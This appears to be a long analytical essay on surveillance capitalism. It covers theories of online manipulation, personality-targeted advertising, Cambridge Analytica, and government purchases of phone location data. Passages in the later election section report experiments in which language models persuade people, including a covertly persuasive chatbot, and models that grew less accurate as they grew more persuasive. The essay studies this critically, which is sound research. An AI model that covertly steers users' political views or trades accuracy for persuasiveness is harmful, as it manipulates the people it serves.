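Susser and colleagues give the most widely discussed account of why that would be wrong. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting her decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her.

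Other philosophers had defined manipulation as any influence that bypasses reason, as pressure that falls short of coercion, or as trickery. Susser and his co-authors are closest to the last of these. On their view, persuasion and coercion are both done in the open, since a persuader offers reasons and a robber makes his threat plain. Lying is one kind of manipulation, because it secretly plants a false belief, but a manipulator can also work on someone's desires, emotions or mental shortcuts. Unlike a nutrition label, a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level to take advantage of people's inattention is plausibly manipulative, though the benefit may justify it.

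The second step is about technology. Records of behaviour reveal both weaknesses that people share and those particular to one person, such as debt, loneliness or a fear of illness. Unlike a billboard, apps and websites can then adapt to each person as she uses them. People also stop noticing a familiar app, as they stop noticing their glasses, so they easily miss influence exerted through it. Uber, for example, has shown drivers who try to stop working how close they are to an earnings target.

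Manipulation can undermine people's autonomy. It can impair their ability to think a choice through, and it can lead them to pursue ends they did not choose, for reasons that are not really theirs. People can still be autonomous without reflecting on every purchase, as long as they could in principle stand behind their motives.

Susser and his co-authors argue that this harm is to the way a person decides, whatever the outcome. Suppose an app secretly steers a man into exercising, which he has always wanted to do. He is healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. They say that manipulation always does some harm, though it is not always wrong, since it might save a life. In their view, the harm extends to democratic politics.

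The argument applies to less of the advertising business than its tone suggests, as its proponents acknowledge. Showing a doctor's contact details to visitors of a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. Their example of a manipulative advertisement is a psychiatrist's, shown to people a company suspects are depressed, at the hours when they feel worst. By the same test, showing bicycle ads to a cyclist does not manipulate her, though it may violate her privacy.

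### Can a manipulated person be autonomous?

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) accept that online technology influences people, but deny that manipulation necessarily means a loss of autonomy. Hancock was one of the three researchers behind the Facebook experiment. The two argue that Susser and his co-authors treat the link as true by definition, in the way that a bachelor must be unmarried. They think it has to be checked in each case, just as many bottles are plastic but one has to check whether a particular bottle is.

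Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, meant to free its users from social convention. It reminds them of their goals, points out where other people's expectations have shaped those goals, and suggests reasons for changing that its algorithm rates as good. Cordula uses it enthusiastically. She drops several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and she trains for a triathlon. She has thought about these changes and endorses them, so she is autonomous on the standard accounts, yet Klenk and Hancock feel that the app has too much power over her and has manipulated her.

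The example is not very convincing against the view it targets. Cordula chose the app because she knew what it was for, and it influences her by presenting reasons to her. If manipulation has to be hidden, she probably hasn't been manipulated. Someone who still feels that the app manipulates Cordula may be reacting to the algorithm's unseen part in deciding what counts as a good reason, which also makes her autonomy less certain.

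Klenk and Hancock also have a more general argument that does not rely on Cordula. Whenever someone endorses what she does, one can ask what reasons led her to endorse it, then how she came to accept those reasons, and so on. She could have been manipulated at any step. If any hidden influence in a person's past destroyed her autonomy, nobody would be autonomous, since nobody chooses their parents or first language.

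This shows that manipulation need not make a person's whole life less her own, but it leaves open whether manipulation can take a particular decision away from her. If an advertiser tricks a woman into taking out a loan on a bad night, she remains an autonomous person, but she can still say that the decision wasn't really hers. For policy, Susser and his co-authors need only the modest claim that secretly exploiting people's weaknesses usually has this effect. But Klenk and Hancock are right that a general claim about what online technology does to people's autonomy is partly empirical, and that a definition cannot prove it.

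### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

In a later article, Klenk disputes the definition itself. He argues that manipulation is sometimes open, and that all its forms share a kind of carelessness. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether his method shows her any reasons for it. When a son says "after all I've done for you" to his mother, she may see exactly what he is doing and give in anyway.

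Susser and his co-authors reply that a person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other, so the son has only attempted manipulation and failed to conceal it. But people who know that a countdown clock on a shopping site is a trick may still hurry. Susser and his co-authors accept that merely telling people that someone is manipulating them does not neutralise the effect, because people would also have to understand who is doing it, how and why.

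Klenk's definition also suits automated advertising better. A lender might ask a platform for as many clicks as possible, and the platform's software might then run the advertisement mostly at two in the morning for people who have just looked up eviction, because that gets the most clicks. Nobody at either company decided to exploit desperate people, so it is hard to identify the intention that the hidden-influence view requires, unless keeping the system running after finding out counts. On Klenk's view, it is enough for manipulation that the lender wanted the clicks and did not care why people clicked.

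Under his definition, a lot of ordinary advertising is manipulative. A perfume company that shows a film star on a beach is not trying to give anyone a reason to prefer its perfume. Many people accept that such advertisements are mildly manipulative, but if they are, manipulation does not distinguish businesses that record behaviour from those that put up posters. Recording behaviour lets a business choose whom to target and when, so the objection depends on how much this ability achieves.

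### Advertisements that match personality

The best-known test of that is a set of three field experiments on Facebook that Sandra Matz and her colleagues published in 2017. The experiments built on the finding that people's Likes reveal their personality. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who liked things associated with a trait. In one experiment, a British beauty retailer advertised to women whose Likes suggested they were extraverts or introverts. One version of the ad encouraged women to dance, and the other said that beauty doesn't have to shout. Both audiences saw both versions.

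In the three experiments, which reached more than 3.5 million people, advertisements that matched the audience's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than advertisements that did not. Some accounts of the research repeat the claim without the base rates. *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science*, for example, calls psychological targeting an efficient way to influence decisions.

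The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 women. If the matching and non-matching advertisements reached equal numbers, a 50% advantage means roughly 234 sales against 156. Matching the advertisement to a woman's personality would then have produced about 80 additional sales among 1.5 million women. A retailer might welcome that gain, since the advertising cost the same either way, but it falls far short of controlling what people buy.

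Even the 80 sales are uncertain. In a 2018 reply, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the researchers had not assigned people to advertisements at random. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform's software selects which members see the advertisement, favouring those it predicts will respond. The extraverts who saw the dancing advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one.

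Matz and her colleagues answered that this optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because an algorithm that found keener shoppers for one version would have helped that version with both audiences. In the experiments, each version did better with the audience it was designed for. But the software optimises separately for every combination of audience and advertisement, so it could in principle favour the combinations in which the two match. Only random assignment of individual people would settle this, and Facebook controls who sees which advertisement.

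Later research has moved to language models, which make it easy to write a different message for every personality. In experiments that Matz and other colleagues published in 2024, people found messages more persuasive when ChatGPT had tailored them to their personality. These were mostly judgements about messages in online studies, which are easier to change than purchases. In other experiments, reported in 2025, a language model persuaded people to choose right or wrong quiz answers more often than human persuaders with a financial incentive did, although it had no profiles of the people it was talking to. A system can therefore be persuasive without knowing much about a person, and evidence that chatbots persuade well does not by itself show that collecting more data makes them more persuasive.

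### Königs's defence of the business

The philosopher Peter Königs argues in "In Defense of 'Surveillance Capitalism'" (2024) that targeted advertising is not especially manipulative and that critics have exaggerated the harms of companies such as Google. A podcast episode about the article, *Surveillance Capitalism: Myth or Reality?*, shows that he also applies this view to political polarisation, mental health and government surveillance.

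His claim about advertising has support from several sources, including his opponents. Susser and his co-authors concede that advertisers worked on people's emotions long before the internet and that much targeted advertising may not be manipulative at all. The effects researchers have measured are small. There is also an innocent explanation for the industry's success. According to *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (2024), American spending on targeted advertising tripled between 2017 and 2022, but advertisers would also pay for a service that only found people who already cycle.

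This defence leaves out one difference between targeting and older advertising. Everyone who watches television sees the same commercial, so a journalist or a regulator can see it too and complain. When a platform shows a loan advertisement only to people who have just looked up eviction, each of them sees an ordinary loan advertisement, with no sign that their search brought it there or that their neighbours are not seeing it. The platform makes use of their vulnerability in choosing who sees the advertisement, and that choice is hidden.

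Harm done so far may also not be the right measure. Another is risk, which appears in the title of Lundgren's (2025) article in the same journal, *The Risk of Surveillance Capitalism*. An argument from risk can accept every finding about past effects. A factory that stores explosives beside a school may have harmed nobody so far, but that is a poor reason to leave the explosives there. Similarly, a company that can tell when teenagers feel worthless may never have used the knowledge, but a new owner or a bad financial year could change that. Véliz's idea of robust privacy rests on the same reasoning.

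This answers Königs only in part. It is a good reply to someone who infers from small effects that collecting the data is safe, but it does not show that today's advertising manipulates people. Critics who rely on risk also have to say how likely the misuse is and how bad it would be, because otherwise the same argument could condemn any powerful technology.

Benn and Lazar, of the Australian National University, offer critics a different way to object while accepting that individual effects are small. They argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are more convincing when directed at the whole system than at each encounter between a company and a user. In their view the real problem is legitimacy. Facebook could adjust what 689,003 people saw without asking them or anyone who represented them, which would be objectionable even if the feed had made all of them slightly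 happier.

### Large effects, or only the attempt?

Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that advertising always tries to influence people, and that it could become unfair when it influences them too much. He thinks the danger is greater when companies also personalise other content, as Facebook did with the feed. By that measure the evidence so far is reassuring, because a fifth of a word and 80 sales are not too much by any reasonable standard. Zuboff's claim that companies threaten people's freedom to decide their own future also depends on effects much larger than these.

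Susser and his co-authors need much less. Suppose an advertisement raises the share of people who buy something from 1% to 1.1%. Among a million people, that means 1,000 additional buyers. If the advertisement announced a price cut, it gave those 1,000 people a reason to buy and wronged none of them. If it was for a betting site and reached gamblers who were trying to stop, on the evening after payday, those 1,000 people have a serious complaint. The increase is the same in both cases. A regulator can use it to work out how many people the advertisement affected, but whether they have a complaint depends on how it affected them.

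A betting company that targets recovering gamblers treats them with contempt even if it wins none of them back and so reduces no one's autonomy, just as a burglar who finds nothing to steal has still broken in. The attempt alone is enough to show that the company acted wrongly, and a few successes would show that particular people lost some autonomy. Only the claim that the business erodes autonomy in general requires large or widespread effects, and nobody has demonstrated these for commercial advertising.

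This is a reason to prefer narrow rules to a general verdict on targeted advertising. Legislators could forbid advertisers to select people by signs of distress, addiction or financial desperation, and they would not first have to prove that such selection increases sales. The rule would not affect the bicycle shop. It would have to cover what the software learns by itself as well as the categories that advertisers choose, or it would not apply to the lender with the two-in-the-morning advertisement.

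Klenk and Hancock ask for empirical work on the broader claim that online technology reduces people's autonomy, but the platforms control the means of doing it well. Facebook could randomise hundreds of thousands of people in a week, while Matz and her colleagues, who bought advertisements like any other customer, could not determine who saw them. The public learned about the emotion experiment only because the researchers published it. The outcry gave other companies a reason to withhold their results rather than to stop running the tests.

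## Cambridge Analytica: personal data and democratic elections

Facebook ran its emotion experiment itself, with its own data, but in the Cambridge Analytica affair an outside researcher collected data from Facebook through a quiz and sold the results to political consultants. Newspapers in Britain and the United States broke the story in March 2018 and reported that the consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The consultancy closed within two months. Many people came to believe that it had swung the election by exploiting voters' personalities.

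### From a quiz to a voter file

The fullest public account comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), the UK data protection regulator. Its staff went through 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and Commissioner Elizabeth Denham reported the findings to Parliament.

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife. About 300,000 people took its personality quiz and let it read their Facebook data, including their Likes. At the time, an app could also read data about its users' friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app reached up to 87 million people this way, or as many as 290 for each person who took the quiz.

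Facebook tightened its rules in April 2014 but gave existing apps until May 2015. It turned down Kogan's request for longer access but left his app running until then. In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract to supply data to SCL Elections, the British firm that mostly traded as Cambridge Analytica.

The quiz supplied personality scores for the people who took it. Kogan's model learned which Likes went with which scores, and used those patterns to estimate the personalities of friends who had not taken it. His company then matched people to SCL's records of American voters by name, date of birth and location. SCL obtained data on about 30 million registered voters. A record could contain someone's name, address, age, voting frequency, probable party and predicted personality, and SCL grouped similar people as possible audiences for advertisements.

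When the story broke, Facebook said that nobody had hacked anything and that everyone involved had consented. The quiz-takers had consented to the app, but hardly to the sale of their data. Their friends had "consented" only by not changing a setting that few of them can have known existed. In an interview (Hendrix, 2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz calls privacy collective, because people who expose data about themselves also expose others. The Cambridge Analytica case illustrates this well, since 300,000 people gave away data on 87 million.

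### The sales pitch and the findings

In a 2016 talk in New York, Alexander Nix, the head of Cambridge Analytica, explained how the firm would campaign for gun rights. Anxious people would see an ad showing a burglar breaking into a house, and people attached to family and tradition would see one showing a father and son out hunting. The firm claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

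The ICO thought this figure was probably an exaggeration. Much of the data came from commercial brokers and voter files that other campaigns could buy too, and the number of facts per person varied a lot. SCL mostly used free, standard software. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its staff worried that the leadership's public claims went beyond what the firm could do.

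Denham could not determine whether any campaign had used Kogan's data in a particular advertisement, though she suspected that some of it had played a part in the 2016 presidential election. She found that the firm had not worked on Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, apart from some early enquiries, and that Kogan's data could not have helped because he had supplied records of American voters.

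Some critics did not accept this. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), Tom Scott called the investigation shallow and said it seemed to take the company's testimony on trust. He pointed out that Canada's privacy regulator had been much harsher about AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked with SCL and for several pro-Brexit campaigns. The regulator found that the firm lacked adequate consent to pass voters' data to Facebook. This is a serious privacy finding, but it does not show that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles changed anyone's vote.

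### Eight years of penalties

David Carroll, an American academic, used British law to ask SCL for the data it held on him. The ICO ordered the firm to deal with his request properly, and a court fined it £18,000 for failing to comply. Nix later received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine, the maximum under British law at the time.

Facebook's settlements in the United States were much larger. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission and $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had accused it of misleading investors about the risk that others would misuse its users' data. In 2022 it agreed to pay $725 million to users who had sued.

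In August 2026 Meta settled with most US states over harm to children for $17 billion. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, noticed that $459 million of this was for Cambridge Analytica. In return, 46 states and two territories gave up further claims over the affair, including any based on facts not yet known. According to Beckedahl (2026), in *Meta beerdigt Cambridge Analytica-Verantwortung*, an important hearing was due in September, and more testimony and internal documents would have followed.

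New Mexico won a $25 billion order against Meta in its own case in October 2026, after a jury had counted 43 million violations (Stan, 2026, *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*). That is about $580 per violation. The violations concerned misleading claims about privacy and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal.

Facebook incurred these penalties for failing to protect data or for misleading people about it. No court has ruled on whether anyone manipulated an election, so the size of the penalties is not evidence that the profiles worked.

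### Four democratic objections

One reason the affair upset people is that political advertisers who know a voter's weaknesses can manipulate her, influencing her in a way that bypasses her judgement. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, use Cambridge Analytica as an example and argue that such manipulation is worse in politics than in shopping, because autonomy plays a more fundamental part in political decisions. A simpler reason is that a tricked voter helps to choose everyone's government, while a tricked shopper is only left with a bad purchase.

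A different complaint concerns public debate, since journalists and rival candidates can answer a claim only if they know that someone has made it. A candidate could promise pensioners higher pensions and promise young workers a cut in the tax that funds those pensions, and neither group would see the other promise. Even if each voter judged what she saw sensibly, the campaign's claims would go unanswered. Véliz describes a similar problem for commercial advertisers in Experientia's *Democracy depends on it*. They could once buy the newspaper and check that their advertisement was in it, but now they often cannot see the advertisements they have paid for.

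Personal data may also give some people more political influence than others. Democracies give everyone one vote, and many philosophers think that citizens should also have a roughly equal chance of influencing politics in other ways. John Rawls called this the fair value of the political liberties. If detailed files on voters win votes, a party that can afford them has an advantage unrelated to its policies, and a platform that owns the files has an even larger advantage.

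Véliz argues that citizens can exercise power only if they are not transparent to it. The festival HowTheLightGetsIn quotes her as saying that in a democracy "the bulk of power needs to be with the people", and that whoever has the data has the power. In the Hendrix interview, she adds that holders of data can decide how others classify and treat people. Following Bertrand Russell, she compares power to energy, which can change from one form into another, and says that regulation should stop economic power from turning into political power.

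The secret ballot helps explain her view. Until 1872, British voters declared their choice in public, and landlords could evict tenants who voted against their wishes. To use this power, landlords only had to know how their tenants had voted, not persuade or deceive them.

Denham, who ran the investigation, also called digital campaigning a positive development because it lets parties reach communities that traditional campaigning misses. A disabled voter, for example, may well prefer a message about accessible buses to one about fishing quotas.

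### Does knowing the voter help to persuade her?

The claim about manipulation needs evidence that personal data make political messages more effective. *On or off topic?*, a paper on issue-based targeting, cites a review of 49 field experiments that found an average persuasive effect of zero in general elections, but positive effects where campaigns had targeted their messages.

Ben Tappin and his colleagues tested targeting directly in a study published in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people each watched either no advertisement or one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers used the responses to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which people. They then showed more than 5,000 other people the advertisement that had done best overall,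 a random one, or one the model had chosen using one to four facts about the viewer.

For a campaign on a single issue, choosing each viewer's advertisement by one fact, such as their party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Adding facts such as age and moral values brought no further gain. The advantage differed a lot between the two policies tested, and it was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, said targeting is "clearly not mind control."

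Rand also explained why political targeting is harder than commercial targeting. A shop learns whether someone bought the product and can adjust its advertising, but a campaign rarely gets reliable information about how people voted. The secret ballot therefore also protects voters by denying campaigns the data they would need to improve their targeting.

Language models removed one obstacle to microtargeting, the cost of writing a different message for every voter. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans on one of four political issues. Some participants read a message for a general audience, others read one that used between one and nine facts about them, such as age, religion and party, and a third group read one that used false information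 about them.

| Message | Average shift in support |
|---|---|
| General audience | 6.20 points |
| Correct facts about the reader | 4.83 points |
| Wrong facts about the reader | 3.12 points |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so the facts had no measurable benefit. Each extra fact added 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument for a policy may work best for most people, or that GPT-4 relied on crude stereotypes of each group. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for customised messages over a single generic one.

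### Conversations with AI

A chatbot can respond to a person's objections, which might make personal information more useful. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged short debates between 900 participants and either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, including sex, age, education and party. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human without them in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the facts.

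The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal facts than without. An *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The odds of agreement were still 48.7% higher with personal facts, with a plausible range from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment was probably too small to settle the question.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations in several ways, including giving the model each person's explanation of their opinion. Personalisation increased the shift in opinion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. A model that was only instructed to be as persuasive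 as possible shifted opinions by about 8.3 points, so the personal data added roughly a twentieth of that.

Instructing the models to give facts and evidence worked far better, adding 2.3 points. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model can therefore use false claims to mislead even a voter who reasons well, without any data about her.

Other results are more favourable to personalisation. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that matching advertisements to personality had small but consistent effects, and estimates that matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That estimate relies on people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was, which don't measure how they would vote. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale? (2026)*, personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in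 one of two studies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* describes research on personalisation as conflicting.

All these experiments guarantee that people pay attention to the message, which no campaign can do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. Participants who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally.

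Over eight weeks, a chatbot that was supposed to persuade its users shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36. In a ballot on the question, the estimated changes would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the smaller one could be due to chance. Four in ten of the people the chatbot was supposed to persuade never came across the subject. The experiment did not compare personalised with impersonal arguments, but the chatbot had little effect over the eight weeks even though many participants had given it personal information.

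Velez and colleagues list reasons why a determined company might do better. It could train a model to persuade, or have it argue harder, though users would then notice more easily. Even the researchers' restrained chatbot struck users as more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it.

The evidence gives little support to the idea that personal data let campaigns steer voters at will. It is weaker, however, on the effects of profiles built from years of behaviour, which Cambridge Analytica claimed to have and outside researchers cannot easily obtain.

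### Keeping people away from the polls

Campaigns can also use data to choose whom to discourage from voting. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, posing as a Black American group, bought a Facebook advertisement that told people not to vote. The agency chose its audience from Facebook's ready-made interests, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X", so it did not need to know anyone's personality.

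In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) had about 13,500 volunteers install software that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 US presidential election. They identified 59,771 advertisements that they considered voter suppression, all from sponsors who had not reported their campaigning to the authorities. Non-white people in mostly non-white counties of closely fought states saw the most. Official records showed that, among people with similar characteristics, 65.9% of those who had seen such an advertisement voted, compared with 67.8% of those who had not.

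The difference was far larger, up to 17 points, among non-white voters in the places the sponsors focused on, although these estimates are imprecise. An average over the whole population can hide an effect on a small group, so the experiments on persuasion could have missed one.

Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, however, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result. The gap lost statistical significance when the researchers compared the exposed people only with those who had seen other political advertisements, or only with those who had seen none. Their definition of suppression also included promoting third-party candidates, which is an ordinary campaign tactic. The study gives good evidence that someone aimed these messages at minority voters, but only suggestive evidence that the messages reduced turnout.

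### Which objections depend on the size of the effect?

The objection that targeting harms public debate does not depend on whether the messages persuade many people. If a campaign tells one group a lie that nobody else can see, its opponents lose the chance to reply. Defenders of targeting point out that politicians have always told different audiences different things, on doorsteps and in letters. But a voter on her doorstep can argue back, and a party needs thousands of volunteers to canvass on a large scale, any of whom might talk to a journalist. Software can show each of a million people a different message without any such witnesses.

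The objection from unequal influence depends on the size of the effect, but small effects can be enough. If a campaign's best advertisement wins over 1% of a million voters, and targeting makes it 70% more effective, targeting wins another 7,000 votes. Trump's margin in Michigan in 2016 was about a quarter of a percentage point, or 2,500 votes in every million. If both parties target equally well, their gains roughly cancel out. The field experiments also suggest that 1% is far too high for a general election, and at a tenth of that rate, targeting would win 700 votes.

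Some of the inequality between campaigns has little to do with surveillance. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 respondents. Theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which advertisements would work, so testing helped, and most of the benefit went to campaigns with enough money to show the most effective ones widely. A ban on personal profiles would not remove this advantage, because the campaigns gained it by asking people what they thought of an advertisement.

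Véliz's argument about transparency does not depend on whether Cambridge Analytica persuaded any voters. A guess about someone's politics does not prove how they voted, but people who want to punish opponents seldom wait for proof. The danger is greatest when a government can get the data. Véliz's slogan that whoever has the data has the power is too simple, because data add to the power of those who already have some means of using them. Cambridge Analytica had files on 30 million voters and collapsed within weeks of the scandal, while Facebook, which had the data, the audience and the money, survived.

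### Archives, European rules and two withdrawals

Facebook and Google opened public archives of political advertisements in 2018. Facebook's archive shows each advertisement, who paid for it, roughly how much they spent, and the age, sex and region of the people who saw it. A journalist can now compare what a campaign promises pensioners with what it promises young workers. This largely answers the objection about public debate, as long as the platform recognises an advertisement as political. The archives do much less to address unequal influence, and nothing to address the files on voters.

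The European Union went further with a regulation that has applied since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label showing the sponsor and whether the ad was targeted. Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it directly from the person and she explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Kogan's method would break these rules, since most of the people in his files had never dealt with him.

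The labels will probably not protect the people who read them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political advertisements matched to participants' personalities kept their persuasive advantage even when shown with a warning. The labels are more useful to reporters, opponents and regulators, who can use them to trace a message to its sponsor.

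Google announced in 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty and requirements that would be hard to implement. The definition of political advertising covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections, so a platform might have to decide whether a charity's appeal about cancer screening counts.

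But the regulation did not require either company to leave. Its limits on targeting apply to personal data, so the companies could have kept selling political advertisements aimed at everyone in a region. In 2020, Google had already restricted election advertisers to choosing audiences by age, sex and postcode, or by the subject of the page. The companies presumably decided that political advertising earned too little to justify the trouble.

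Their withdrawal ended targeted political advertising on the largest platforms in Europe, and with it a cheap way for new parties and small charities to reach people who had never heard of them. An established party with a large following can still post for free. Facebook's software selects who sees the post using the same records of behaviour, and the post does not appear in the advertising archive because nobody has paid for it.

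## Location data sold to governments: privacy as protection against power

A government with files on millions of people can stop a driver, search a house or deport a family, which Cambridge Analytica could not do. Several US agencies have bought records of where people's phones have been, and many of those records come from the advertising system that funds free apps.

### From a phone app to a government database

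Suppose a nurse installs a free weather app and lets it use her location. The app may contain a broker's code that sends the phone's coordinates and advertising identifier directly to the broker. If the app sells its advertising space by auction, a broker can also take her location from the bid requests, as Mobilewalla did with other people's locations. A broker that gathers records from thousands of apps may receive her phone's location dozens of times a day.

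The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued for documents about the trade, names Venntel and Babel Street among the firms that compile such records and market them to government agencies. Agents search the records through a web portal. According to a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document that BuzzFeed News reported on in 2020, the department's records listed each device by its advertising identifier, without a name, and showed only where the device had been and when.

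An agent can often find the name anyway. Suppose the nurse's city has a million phones, of which 200 spend the night in her block and 200 spend the day at her hospital. If where people live had nothing to do with where they work, the expected number of phones that do both would be 200 × 200 / 1,000,000, or 0.04. Hospital staff tend to live near the hospital, so the real number is higher, but one more place, such as her church, will usually single her out. The agent then only has to look up who lives at the address. In a 2013 study of the phone records of 1.5 million people, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and his colleagues found that four places and times were enough to distinguish 95% of them from everyone else.

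### What the agencies bought

In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, its internal watchdog, found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had broken federal law in buying and using location data. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and about 70 other members of Congress cited the findings in a letter asking for a new investigation. Employees had shared passwords to the phone-tracking databases, supervisors had never checked the logs for abuse, and one employee had used the data to track coworkers. The breaches mainly concerned privacy reviews that the agencies should have completed first, so the inspector general did not decide whether buying the data without a warrant was constitutional.

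ICE ended its programme in 2023. Two years later it gave the surveillance company Penlink a no-bid contract that included Webloc, a location-tracking product. Cox (2026) reported in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* that an internal DHS document confirms CBP had also used data from the advertising industry, which often come from video games, dating services and fitness trackers. ICE has since said that it wants more advertising data for its investigations.

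The FBI also buys location data. Its director, Kash Patel, confirmed this to the Senate in March 2026, contradicting what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023 (The Washington Times, 2026). In 2020 the news site Vice reported that the military's Special Operations Command had bought access to a Babel Street tool, and that the broker X-Mode had collected locations from Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app, and sold data to military contractors. Local police have used a cheaper product, Fog Reveal. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that it covered about 250 million devices and cost as little as $7,500 a year.

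Some products combine location data with other personal records. *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), an open letter from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other campaign groups, objects to ICE's contract for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product that draws on addresses, utility records, vehicle registrations, licence plates and social media. The signatories suspect that the contract also covers investigations of voter fraud, which have little to do with the reasons people give their addresses to electricity companies.

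CBP said in 2024 that its suppliers had verified people's consent to the sale of their location. Wyden and his colleagues say this is false. In January 2025 the FTC concluded a case against Venntel and its parent company, Gravy Analytics, for selling location data without valid consent. It had brought a similar case against X-Mode a year earlier. The Techdirt article collection *location data*, by Bode, Cushing and Masnick, describes an 8–1 Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 that upheld the Federal Communications Commission's power to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations.

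In the same month as the order against Gravy, a hacker published a sample of the company's files. It contained tens of millions of location records, including some from the White House, the Kremlin and military bases. The files also listed thousands of apps, and several of the companies behind them, including Tinder, said they had no dealings with Gravy. Their denials could well be true if Gravy or its suppliers took the data from advertising auctions. But in that case, users can hardly have agreed to a sale that the app's maker didn't know about.

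### Demanding and buying

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to carry out a search, and a judge grants one if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. But since the 1970s, courts have generally held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been.

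The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, the police had obtained a warrant that made Google hand over data on the phones within 150 metres of the building around that time. Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search, although the data covered only a couple of hours. Justice Elena Kagan rejected the government's argument that users had voluntarily shared their location with Google, because the company had repeatedly prompted them to switch the service on and had not told them how often it would record their location. The Court left open whether the warrant was valid.

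In both cases the government had forced a company to hand over data. As Criminal Legal News points out, courts have not squarely decided whether buying the same kind of data counts as a search. According to the ACLU, ICE argues in a memo that its purchases differ from *Carpenter* because the data are tied to advertising identifiers and not to names or phone numbers. The nurse's case shows that this difference does little to protect her.

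A better argument for the agencies is that the warrant requirement limits the state's power to compel, and brokers sell voluntarily. If a hedge fund can buy the nurse's location data, it seems strange to stop only the police, who might use it to catch a murderer. Senator Tom Cotton defended the FBI's purchases as legitimate.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, reply that if people do not give up their privacy by using an ordinary phone, it makes little sense for the warrant requirement to depend on whether the government pays for the data. The broker's willingness to sell does not show that the nurse was willing, and the government, unlike the hedge fund, can arrest her. Laperruque and Ringrose nevertheless expect the courts to take years to settle the question, partly because people cannot challenge a purchase they never hear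 about.

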